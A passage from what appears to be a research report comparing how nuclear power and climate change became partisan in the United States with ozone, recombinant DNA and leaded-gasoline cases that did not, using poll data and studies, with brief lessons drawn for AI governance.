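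Weak demand and rising costs had already ended the reactor boom before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the accident probably made a recovery much harder. Utilities abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before 1979, even though abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than dropping a plan.

### What the accidents did to opinion

All three accidents drew public attention to nuclear power, and pollsters asked many more questions about it after each one. The accidents changed opinion less, and less consistently, than people tend to assume.

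Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, fell again when a presidential commission reported on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Even before the accident, in October 1978, Harris had found for the first time that most people opposed a plant in their own community, by 56 percent to 35.

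There is less agreement about Chernobyl's effect on public opinion. APS's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* argues that it turned American ambivalence into firm opposition. De Kirby and Nordhaus reply that support fell more in the few years before Chernobyl than after it. Such disputes are hard to settle because poll results depend on how questions are worded. In a March 1999 poll that APS cites, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favored it. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) reported that 45 percent supported using nuclear energy.

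Energy prices also affect support for nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite an analysis of nearly 50 years of polls in which worries about energy supply explained about as much of the variation in support as all three accidents combined.

The same accident could have different effects in different countries. After Three Mile Island, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Within three days of Fukushima, the German government canceled plans to extend its reactors' lives, and within three months it had promised to close them all by 2022. In the United States, a majority still told Gallup two weeks after the accident that nuclear plants were safe.

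Germany's past politics help explain its reaction to Fukushima. Its anti-nuclear movement had helped create the Green Party, and a government that included the Greens had already decided once to phase out nuclear power. France had committed itself to reactors after the oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and protesters there had much less success. By the time the accident gave German opponents an opportunity, they had spent decades building the organizations that could use it.

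### How wide the party gap is

Gallup has long asked Americans whether they favor using nuclear energy to generate electricity. The figures below come from Gallup's report for 2019, its report for 2025, *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, and accounts of earlier polls in Electricity Forum's *Support for nuclear power hits new high* (2010) and Common Dreams (2016).

| Year | All adults in favor | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
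|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62% | 74% | 51% | 23 points |
| 2015 | 51% | 68% | 42% | 26 points |
| 2016 | 44% | 53% | 34% | 19 points |
| 2019 | 49% | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
| 2025 | 61% | 74% | 46% | 28 points |

The gap between the two parties' supporters is real, but both groups moved in the same direction each time. We would expect this if both were responding to events such as changes in energy prices, which suggests that politicization is only partial. But de Kirby and Nordhaus also cite evidence of politicization, a study in which people with more scientific knowledge and better quantitative skills disagreed more along ideological lines.

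Other questions produce smaller gaps. When Pew asked in spring 2025 about building more nuclear plants, 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats were in favor, a gap of 17 points. Men and women differed more than the parties did, with 74 percent of men and 44 percent of women in favor. The party gap on offshore drilling was 52 points.

The newest polls show that support for nuclear power is recovering in both parties. Pew found 59 percent of all adults in favor of more plants in 2025, up from 43 percent in 2020. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46 percent in March 2026 thought the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure since Gallup first asked in 2013. The gap between Republicans, at 52 percent, and Democrats, at 42 percent, was the narrowest for any of six energy sources. But 53 percent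 of Americans would oppose a plant in their own area.

In a Pew survey from the same month, 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats said the federal government should encourage nuclear power, up from 42 and 32 percent in 2022 (Kennedy and Kikuchi). Support rose in both parties, but the gap between them widened from 10 points to 16. Bisconti Research (2026), which specializes in polling on nuclear energy, calls polarization over it a myth because most people are only somewhat for or against it. Mild opinions can still differ by party, though, and these do to some extent.

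Leaders of both parties now back nuclear power. In 2024, under Joe Biden, Congress passed a law to speed up the deployment of advanced reactors. In May 2025, Donald Trump signed four executive orders aimed at quadrupling nuclear generation within 25 years. Technology companies also want reactors to power AI data centers. If voters do take cues from their leaders, the agreement between the parties may be one reason support has grown on both sides.

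### What countries gave up

Heninger's case study belongs to a project by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, on technologies that people could have profited from but held back because of their risks. He estimates what the United States lost by making new reactors too expensive. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and he supposes that nuclear power replaced fossil fuels for a fifth of that, or 800 terawatt-hours. Multiplying by typical death rates, which include air pollution and accidents, gives the following:

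| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year from 800 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 20,000 |
| Natural gas | 3 | 2,400 |
| Nuclear power | 0.03 | 24 |

Replacing coal with nuclear power would also save about $16 billion a year in direct costs if better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, which is a large assumption. The highest death figure also applies only if nuclear power replaces coal alone, and by 2022 coal supplied just 20 percent of American electricity.

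Germany is a stronger example, because it closed reactors that were already working. Heninger cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of the closure of about half of them. They estimated that the closures cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that air pollution from the replacement power killed about 1,100 more people a year. In return, Germany avoided waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

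After Chernobyl, 70 to 80 percent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after Fukushima. That government had estimated the cost of abandoning nuclear power at more than €50 billion, though a high estimate helped its case for new plants.

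### The case for caution

Some critics think comparisons like these make the public look more foolish than it was. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* argues that nobody knows the harm from nuclear power as precisely as its advocates claim. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from 200 to 985,000. A group of United Nations and other agencies estimated 4,000, but counted only people in the most contaminated area. Lisbeth Gronlund, a nuclear weapons expert, counted everyone the fallout reached and estimated at least 27,000 cancer deaths.

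The death rate in Heninger's table is also low partly because people were careful. Most reactors need cooling even after operators shut them down, so safety depends on competent staff and expensive precautions. Fukushima Daiichi had a sea wall 5.7 meters high when the tsunami struck. The Onagawa plant, closer to the center of the earthquake, had a wall of 14.7 meters and shut down safely. If the public had worried less, more plants might have been as poorly protected as Fukushima Daiichi.

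Waste is another objection. The United States still has no permanent store for used fuel, so the fuel stays at the power plants. Civilian programs can also help a country build nuclear weapons, although Heninger notes that this doesn't explain why countries already able to build them turned against reactors.

People also had reasons to distrust official assurances. The Soviet government kept information about Chernobyl secret. After Three Mile Island, majorities of Americans consistently told pollsters that the company running the plant had concealed the danger. If the people who report a risk might be hiding something, the public can sensibly assume the risk is higher than they say.

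These arguments justify strict rules and independent inspectors, but they give less support for closing working reactors while coal plants keep running. Even Gronlund's estimate of 27,000 deaths is less than a year and a half of the coal deaths in Heninger's American scenario. The estimate of 985,000 would change the comparison, but it rests on the assumption that the accident caused every death among the cleanup crews.

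### What carries over to AI

The history of nuclear power supports a narrow conclusion about AI. Public fear can restrain a profitable technology, even one that governments have promoted, and the restraint may be out of proportion to the risk. Germany provides the clearest evidence, since it closed working reactors and paid heavily to replace them.

Reactors were unusually easy to restrain, however. Each one needed a site, a license and years of construction, which gave opponents many chances to stop it. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead. People trying to restrain AI may not have these advantages.

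People can also fear a technology less than its danger warrants. Coal killed far more people than nuclear power but alarmed the public less, because its victims died one at a time from a familiar cause. People might likewise fear a dangerous AI system too little if it felt familiar and useful.

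## How did beliefs about fossil fuels and climate become partisan?

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which warms the planet. In 1990 Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about global warming. Today most Democrats say its effects have begun, and most Republicans disagree. Republicans and Democrats also differ on nuclear power, but their opinions on it tend to shift in the same direction when events change. Their opinions on climate moved in opposite directions, even as the scientific evidence grew stronger.

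### How far the parties moved apart

Since the late 1990s, Gallup has asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table shows the share who said yes. The 1998 figures come from Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013), the 2001–2010 figures from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

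| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Only part of this gap comes from Republicans turning away from the science. Between 1998 and 2026, agreement fell by 19 points among Republicans but rose by 36 among Democrats. Republicans moved further on what causes the warming. In 2001, 52 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats blamed pollution from human activities. By 2026, the figures were 28 and 90 percent.

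Gallup surveys different people each year, so some of the change may come from people switching parties while keeping their beliefs. But the gap is now so large that party-switching is unlikely to explain all of it.

The split extends to other environmental problems. Guber combined answers about six of them, including water pollution and the loss of rainforests, into a worry score from 0 to 18. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, she found that a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. In 2010 the parties were further apart on global warming than on any of the other national problems she compared, including health care and illegal immigration.

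Disagreement about policy is just as wide. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, and that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked the question. But the gaps on factual questions are better evidence of politicization.

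Other countries have not split in this way. Jeffrey Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (AI Impacts, 2024) compares 17 rich economies using a 2021 Pew survey that asked people whether they would change how they live and work to limit climate change. Seven of the 17, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, had no significant gap between left and right. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. South Koreans and the French see strong conflict between their parties on other matters, so general hostility between parties can't be the whole cause of the American gap.

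In the late 1970s, Democrats in the United States were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment, but by the end of the 1980s that gap had closed. Republican presidents backed international environmental agreements, including the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer and the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Any explanation of the partisan split therefore has to account for why it opened in the United States and why it did so after 1990.

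### A strategy borrowed from the tobacco industry

One explanation is that companies with money at stake taught the public to doubt the science. In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of American tobacco companies met in New York and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that promised research and denied there was proof that cigarettes caused cancer. A tobacco executive later wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies didn't need to show that smoking was safe, because as long as the question seemed open, smokers had a reason to continue and politicians had a reason to wait.

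In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same strategy through later disputes, some of them involving the same people. When scientists in the early 1980s blamed power plants for acid rain, utilities and the Reagan administration said the matter needed more study. The physicist Fred Singer, who sat on a White House panel on acid rain, later disputed the evidence on global warming. The physicist Frederick Seitz helped a tobacco company distribute research money before he co-founded the Marshall Institute, a think tank that later questioned climate science. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum suggested that AI companies might one day copy the strategy.

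Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks, some with industry money, promoted scientists who disputed the mainstream view. McCright and Dunlap argue that journalists, by quoting "both sides", gave these scientists far more attention than their evidence deserved.

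The best evidence that a company knew better concerns Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known forecast of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16 in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, converted the graphs into numbers, and compared each forecast with the warming that followed.

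Ten of the 16 forecasts, or 63 percent, matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Of the six that missed, four predicted too little warming and two too much. Some graphs contained several forecasts based on different assumptions about emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, ten of 12 matched, or 83 percent. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.2 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists predicted.

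Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Forecasts from the company's own models averaged 72 percent. The three forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes in 2013. The University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes the company's reply that its understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". That is partly fair, since its scientists published some of these forecasts in journals, but it doesn't explain why executives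 told the public something different from what those scientists had found. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits over climate deception, but other people can check their calculations.

The Exxon study shows what the company knew, but not whether its public statements changed anyone's mind. The evidence on that question is weaker. Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017) complained that research blaming the party divide on doubt spread through the media had relied largely on speculation.

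The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied the climate news Americans would have seen and summarized their results in *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay. Between 1984 and 2014, people or groups that denied climate science appeared in no more than 25 percent of news articles on the subject. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 percent of their messages denied the science, and most of those came during the fight over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from about 45 percent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014.

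One article in four is still a lot of exposure for a view that few climate scientists held. The timing is a bigger problem for the industry explanation, because the campaign of doubt peaked in the late 1990s, when the parties had barely begun to separate, and the gap kept growing for decades. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, who could then have influenced voters. If so, the industry's money mattered, but most voters never encountered its arguments directly.

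### Signals from politicians

Elite cues are another possible cause, and the fight over the Kyoto treaty gave researchers an early chance to observe their effect. In the fall of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for the treaty while conservative groups campaigned against it. A team led by the psychologist Jon Krosnick surveyed Americans before and after the campaigns. Guber recounts that overall opinion hardly changed, but a party divide began to form as strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. The effect was largest among people who knew little about the subject.

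*Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) combined 74 surveys to track public concern about climate change each quarter from 2002 to 2013, and used a statistical model to compare possible causes of its rises and falls. Signals from political leaders, campaigns by advocacy groups, the weather and the economy all had an effect. News coverage did too, but it mostly followed the politicians and the economy. Efforts to give the public scientific information had no effect. The study measured concern across the whole public, so it doesn't show directly why the parties' views diverged.

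In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans' skepticism about climate change was more a reaction against Democrats than a result of following their own leaders. They found that prominent Democrats appeared in more than half of news stories about climate at some points, and nearly always supported climate science or climate policy. Republican politicians appeared less and less often after 2001, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than 20 percent of their messages cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007, the year after he released a film on the subject.

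Merkley and Stecula found that Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in climate news. They then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more skeptical answers than those who did not.

The experiment is good evidence that a message from the other party can repel people, but it is less certain that this happened in the 2000s. If Gore's film had set off a backlash, the share of Republicans who believed warming had begun should have fallen soon after it came out. In McCright and Dunlap's yearly figures, that share rose from 41 percent in 2005 to 45 percent in 2006 and 46 percent in 2007. Changes that small could be chance, but they give no sign of a backlash.

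The large fall came later, from 42 percent in 2008 to 32 percent in 2009 and 29 percent in 2010. The recession may have been part of the cause, since Democrats also became less convinced in 2009, but only Democrats' belief later recovered. Republican politicians also turned openly against climate science in those years. McCright and Dunlap report that skepticism became a test of loyalty for Republican candidates in 2010. By Barack Obama's second term, according to Merkley and Stecula, more than 40 percent of Republican messages opposed climate science or climate policy. The record is therefore better evidence that voters respond to politicians in general than that Democrats alone caused the split.

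A comparison with evolution strengthens the general claim. Scientists agree about evolution and global warming, but many American conservatives doubt both. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt global warming, but no more likely to doubt evolution. A general conservative distrust of science would not produce that difference. It would be expected if people picked up doubts about climate from political debate and doubts about evolution elsewhere, such as at church. Tesler also found that opinion on climate varied with how politicians talked about it, over time and between countries.

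Party signals can even override the quality of an argument. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They gave Americans arguments, some strong and some weak, for and against offshore drilling and a law to let some young immigrants stay in the country. Some participants read nothing about the parties, some read which side each party took and that the two were not far apart, and some read that the parties were sharply divided.

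People in the first two groups generally favored the side with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were sharply divided sided with their own party even when its argument was weak, and they were more confident in the opinion they formed. The experiment was about policies, not scientific facts, but it suggests that visible conflict between parties changes how people use evidence.

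### Why better-informed people disagree more

If ignorance caused the divide, the divide should be smallest among people who know the most science. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, tested their scientific knowledge and mathematical skill, and asked about their values. One group of participants favored hierarchy and individual freedom, while another favored equality and looking after the community.

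On average, people with higher test scores were slightly less worried about climate change. But higher scores went with slightly more worry among people who favored equality and community, and with less worry among those who favored hierarchy and individual freedom. The two groups disagreed most among people with the highest scores.

Kahan argues that people use their reasoning to protect their standing in a group. One voter's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a person who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it may lose their trust. Accepting the group's view can therefore be sensible for each person even when the combined result harms everyone. People who are good with evidence are better at finding reasons to keep their group's view.

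McCright and Dunlap found a similar pattern in ten years of Gallup polls. Among people without a college degree, Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to say that warming had begun. Among graduates the gap was 34 points. The difference was even larger when they compared people by how well they said they understood the issue:

| Understanding of global warming | Democrats who say it has begun | Republicans who say it has begun | Partisan gap |
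|---|---|---|---|
| Less than very well | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Very well | 79% | 37% | 42 points |

Another possible explanation for these results is that educated people follow politics more closely, so they hear more of what their party's leaders say. They could end up further apart without using their intelligence to defend anything. Neither Kahan's survey nor the Gallup polls can distinguish between the two explanations, because both compare different people at one time and don't observe anyone reasoning.

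The history gives some support to the simpler account. During the Kyoto debate, party divisions appeared mainly among people who knew little about warming, but by 2008 they appeared mainly among people who said they knew a lot. If skill at defending one's group caused the split, knowledgeable people should have divided first. Guber concludes that nothing in the subject itself makes informed people disagree, and that they divide once they learn where the parties stand. But the two studies measured different things, so the reversal is suggestive at most.

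Protecting one's identity also can't explain the split by itself, because people everywhere care about fitting in and did so before 1990. Something first had to turn beliefs about the climate into a sign of party loyalty. After that, Kahan's mechanism could help explain why more evidence failed to bring the parties back into agreement.

### Rejecting a problem because of its remedy

Conservatives may also have doubted global warming because they disliked the proposed remedies, most of which involved taxes, regulation or international treaties. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this idea in *Solution Aversion* (2014) by showing Americans a scientific estimate of future warming together with a possible remedy, then asking whether they agreed with the estimate. The remedy was government regulation for some participants, and the free market and new technology for others.

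Among Republicans, 22 percent agreed with the estimate when the remedy was regulation and 55 percent when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. But Republicans aren't the only people who reason this way. In another experiment, Campbell and Kay described violent home break-ins and presented either looser or tighter gun laws as the remedy. People who favored gun control thought break-ins were less of a problem when the remedy was looser gun laws.

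A 33-point change from altering only the remedy is very large, and it shows that some professed disbelief is really an objection to policy. But the participants answered minutes after reading a short text, and the samples were small. Someone who agrees with an estimate in an experiment may reject it again after hearing it from a politician they dislike.

Solution aversion also fits the timing fairly well. Expensive remedies reached the national agenda in 1993, when the Clinton administration proposed a broad tax on energy, and again with Kyoto in 1997. But it fits earlier evidence about voters less well. Guber cites a 1998 study by Klineberg and colleagues, which found that liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about environmental problems even though they disagreed about spending and regulation. Conservatives at that time could dislike the remedy and still accept the problem.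 Conservative parties in other countries also dislike taxes, but in several of those countries left and right largely agree about climate. An unwelcome remedy probably gave Republican leaders a motive to question the science and their voters a reason to listen.

### Planting doubt and correcting it

Opinions about climate change are now so settled that researchers can learn little from them about how politicized skepticism takes hold. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Toby Bolsen and James Druckman instead studied two newer energy technologies, carbon nanotubes and fracking. Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon that can help turn sunlight into electricity, and fracking uses high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas from rock.

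They divided a national sample of Americans into groups. One group read nothing about what scientists thought, and another read that scientists agreed in supporting the technology. Others read the same statement along with a claim that politics had influenced the science and made it hard to trust. Some of these participants were warned beforehand to disregard such claims, while others received a correction afterwards.

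The statement of agreement raised support for the technology, but the claim about politics canceled its effect without refuting the scientists or offering contrary evidence. This is the tobacco strategy on a small scale, and many of the people it worked on had no earlier opinion about nanotubes to defend.

Warnings largely protected people against the claim. Corrections also helped, but less reliably, and they worked best on people whom the researchers had encouraged to form an accurate opinion. So preventing this kind of doubt is easier than removing it. However, the experiment measured opinions right after a single message, while real campaigns last for years. A warning also requires someone who sees the campaign coming and is trusted by the people it targets.

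### Could advocates have prevented the split?

Heninger thinks the American split was avoidable. He argues that broad causes, such as conservative support for small government, can't explain it, because they already existed in the 1980s and also exist in other countries. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his 2024 report, he blames particular decisions about alliances.

During the 1980s, environmentalists and climate scientists worked with Democrats in Congress, especially Gore, and neglected Republicans who were still open to persuasion. They and their allies then lost two fights over what Heninger considers badly designed policies. The tax proposed in 1993 would have applied to energy in general, not carbon dioxide, and exempted favored industries. The Kyoto Protocol put no emissions limits on developing countries, although the Senate had already voted unanimously against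 any such treaty. These fights gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans.

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger calls the choices of fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks "more blameworthy" than those of environmentalists. He focuses on environmentalists because other movements can learn from what they did. He points out that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism, so environmentalists might still have won over some of the others. He also warns against drawing too much from one case.

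*A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, a response on the forum LessWrong, says the report gives little evidence for this. Heninger shows that Gore and Clinton made the issue more partisan, but he says little about what the environmental movement decided or which Republicans it could have recruited. He reaches his conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations, which works only if he has considered all of them.

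The reviewer proposes an explanation that he may have missed. Serious climate policy would cost fossil fuel companies a lot, and the companies and the environmentalists were each strong enough to win the support of a major party. On this view, a partisan split was bound to happen once governments proposed policies that hurt the industry, as they did in the 1990s.

The comparison between countries settles less than Heninger suggests. Most of the places without a gap, such as Japan, South Korea, France and Taiwan, produce little oil or gas, so their companies had less to defend, as the reviewer's theory would predict. Britain had a large oil industry in the North Sea and still avoided the split. That one exception makes it hard to call the American outcome inevitable, but it doesn't show that better choices by environmentalists would have prevented it.

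Heninger's claims about the consequences of partisanship are better supported. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* notes that the Senate unanimously ratified four international environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. Between 1989 and 2001, the United States signed four others that the Senate refused to ratify. The later treaties may have been more expensive, which would also have lost them votes. Still, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so it usually needs votes from both parties.

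### Leaders divided before voters did

Politicians divided before voters did, which suggests that cues from political elites were the immediate cause of the split among voters. Members of Congress were already dividing by party over environmental laws in the early 1970s, according to studies that Guber cites, while voters of the two parties differed only modestly. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders began to attack climate science itself. Surveys first detected voters splitting by party during the Kyoto campaign in 1997, and after 1998 a gap opened on whether warming had begun.

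The long delay shows that disagreement among politicians does not make voters' beliefs partisan unless voters notice it. By Merkley and Stecula's count, politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate news around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and in over half by 2014, so the party positions became much easier to notice.

Politicians also react to events and to their supporters. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that members adapted what they said about climate to the news. By 2010 a Republican who accepted climate science risked losing a primary election to one who did not, so voters were influencing leaders too. The evidence that leaders shifted before voters did is strongest for the 1990s.

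Elite cues also explain more of the pattern than the other mechanisms do. They can explain why voters split in the United States but not in countries whose leaders agreed, and why the split came in the late 1990s and not before. They can also explain why conservatives who follow the news doubt global warming more than other conservatives do, but don't doubt evolution more. But elite cues don't explain why Republican leaders changed their position. Industry money and dislike of regulation are the most likely reasons, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

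## Why did other technological risks escape a party divide?

Nuclear power and fossil fuels both came to divide American voters by party. Both involved a large industry and an argument about what scientists knew, but so did other risks that never divided the parties. Those features alone can't explain the divide, so we need to compare the two groups. Four of the cases that didn't divide the parties are well documented: the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, early genetic engineering, leaded gasoline and genetically modified crops.

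### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

The CFC industry's first response resembled that of the tobacco companies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative". Companies asked for a few years' delay and warned that 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs. Without waiting for a ban, consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, which was easy because hardly anyone depended on them. In 1978, the government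 banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays.

The ban left American producers with too many factories and thin profits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that this is why DuPont later changed sides. By the late 1970s its scientists had found several substitutes, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s, and the next year DuPont came out in favor of international limits. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals could make them, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Customers had little reason to fight limits, since CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

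DuPont said it had simply followed the science. That fits its March 1988 decision to stop making CFCs, made within a week of a major scientific report, but not its change of position in 1986, when the evidence was still disputed. Benedick (2005), who led the treaty negotiations for the United States, says in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes at the time of the talks. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

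Within the Reagan administration, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opponents of a strong treaty and Secretary of State George Shultz led its supporters, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). One White House aide warned that the administration could find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party". In May 1987 Reagan's own economic advisers, initially skeptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 990,000 American deaths and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. In June Reagan overruled Hodel's side on every disputed point. His environmental chief, Lee Thomas, later told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that business was too.

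The Montreal Protocol, signed that September, required a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. Some Republicans later attacked it. In 1995 Tom DeLay, the House Republican whip, introduced a bill to repeal the ban on making CFCs, but by then producers had invested in substitutes and the bill failed.

Every country has now ratified the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level around 2066. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors it, attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the layer to recover this century.

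Sunstein argues that the ozone treaty succeeded because the United States had much to gain and little to lose. The government expected it to cost the country $21 billion, while an influential estimate for the Kyoto Protocol on climate was $325 billion. This difference explains why the United States joined one treaty and not the other, but it doesn't explain party division. Senators of both parties voted for the ozone treaty, and in 1997 senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against accepting a climate treaty on Kyoto's terms because of the high cost.

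### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

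The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

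Politicians did get involved. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had examined them. Congress considered several bills but passed none. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the fears were foolish, while the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH rules were far too weak. But scientists were arguing with one another, and universities with their neighbors, and the parties never took sides. After years without a known accident, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

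The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is a popular model for governing AI, but the conditions were unusually easy. The biotechnology industry barely existed, the pause on some experiments lasted seven months, and no voter had to give anything up.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 a General Motors researcher found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Three years later five workers at a New Jersey plant making the compound died of lead poisoning. The sellers suspended sales in 1925, then resumed them after a federal committee found no good reason for a ban. For the next four decades the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, a doctor paid by the industry. He maintained that people naturally had lead in their bodies and that ordinary amounts did no harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this with evidence that Americans carried about a hundred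 times the natural amount.

Leaded gasoline lost industry support partly because of efforts to reduce other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970, which Richard Nixon signed, forced carmakers to reduce exhaust pollution. They planned to use catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so General Motors wanted unleaded fuel even though it had helped found the company that sold the lead additive.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required many gas stations to offer unleaded gasoline from 1974 and limited the lead in other gasoline. Reagan's officials considered loosening those limits. Instead, in 1985, the EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90 percent, after its economists found that the health benefits would greatly exceed the cost. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell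 leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

The lead industry promoted reassuring science for much longer than the lifetime of the Global Climate Coalition, the industry group that fought limits on emissions, but no lasting party divide followed. So an industry campaign to cast doubt on a risk is not enough to make it partisan, although it can delay action for decades.

### Genetically modified crops

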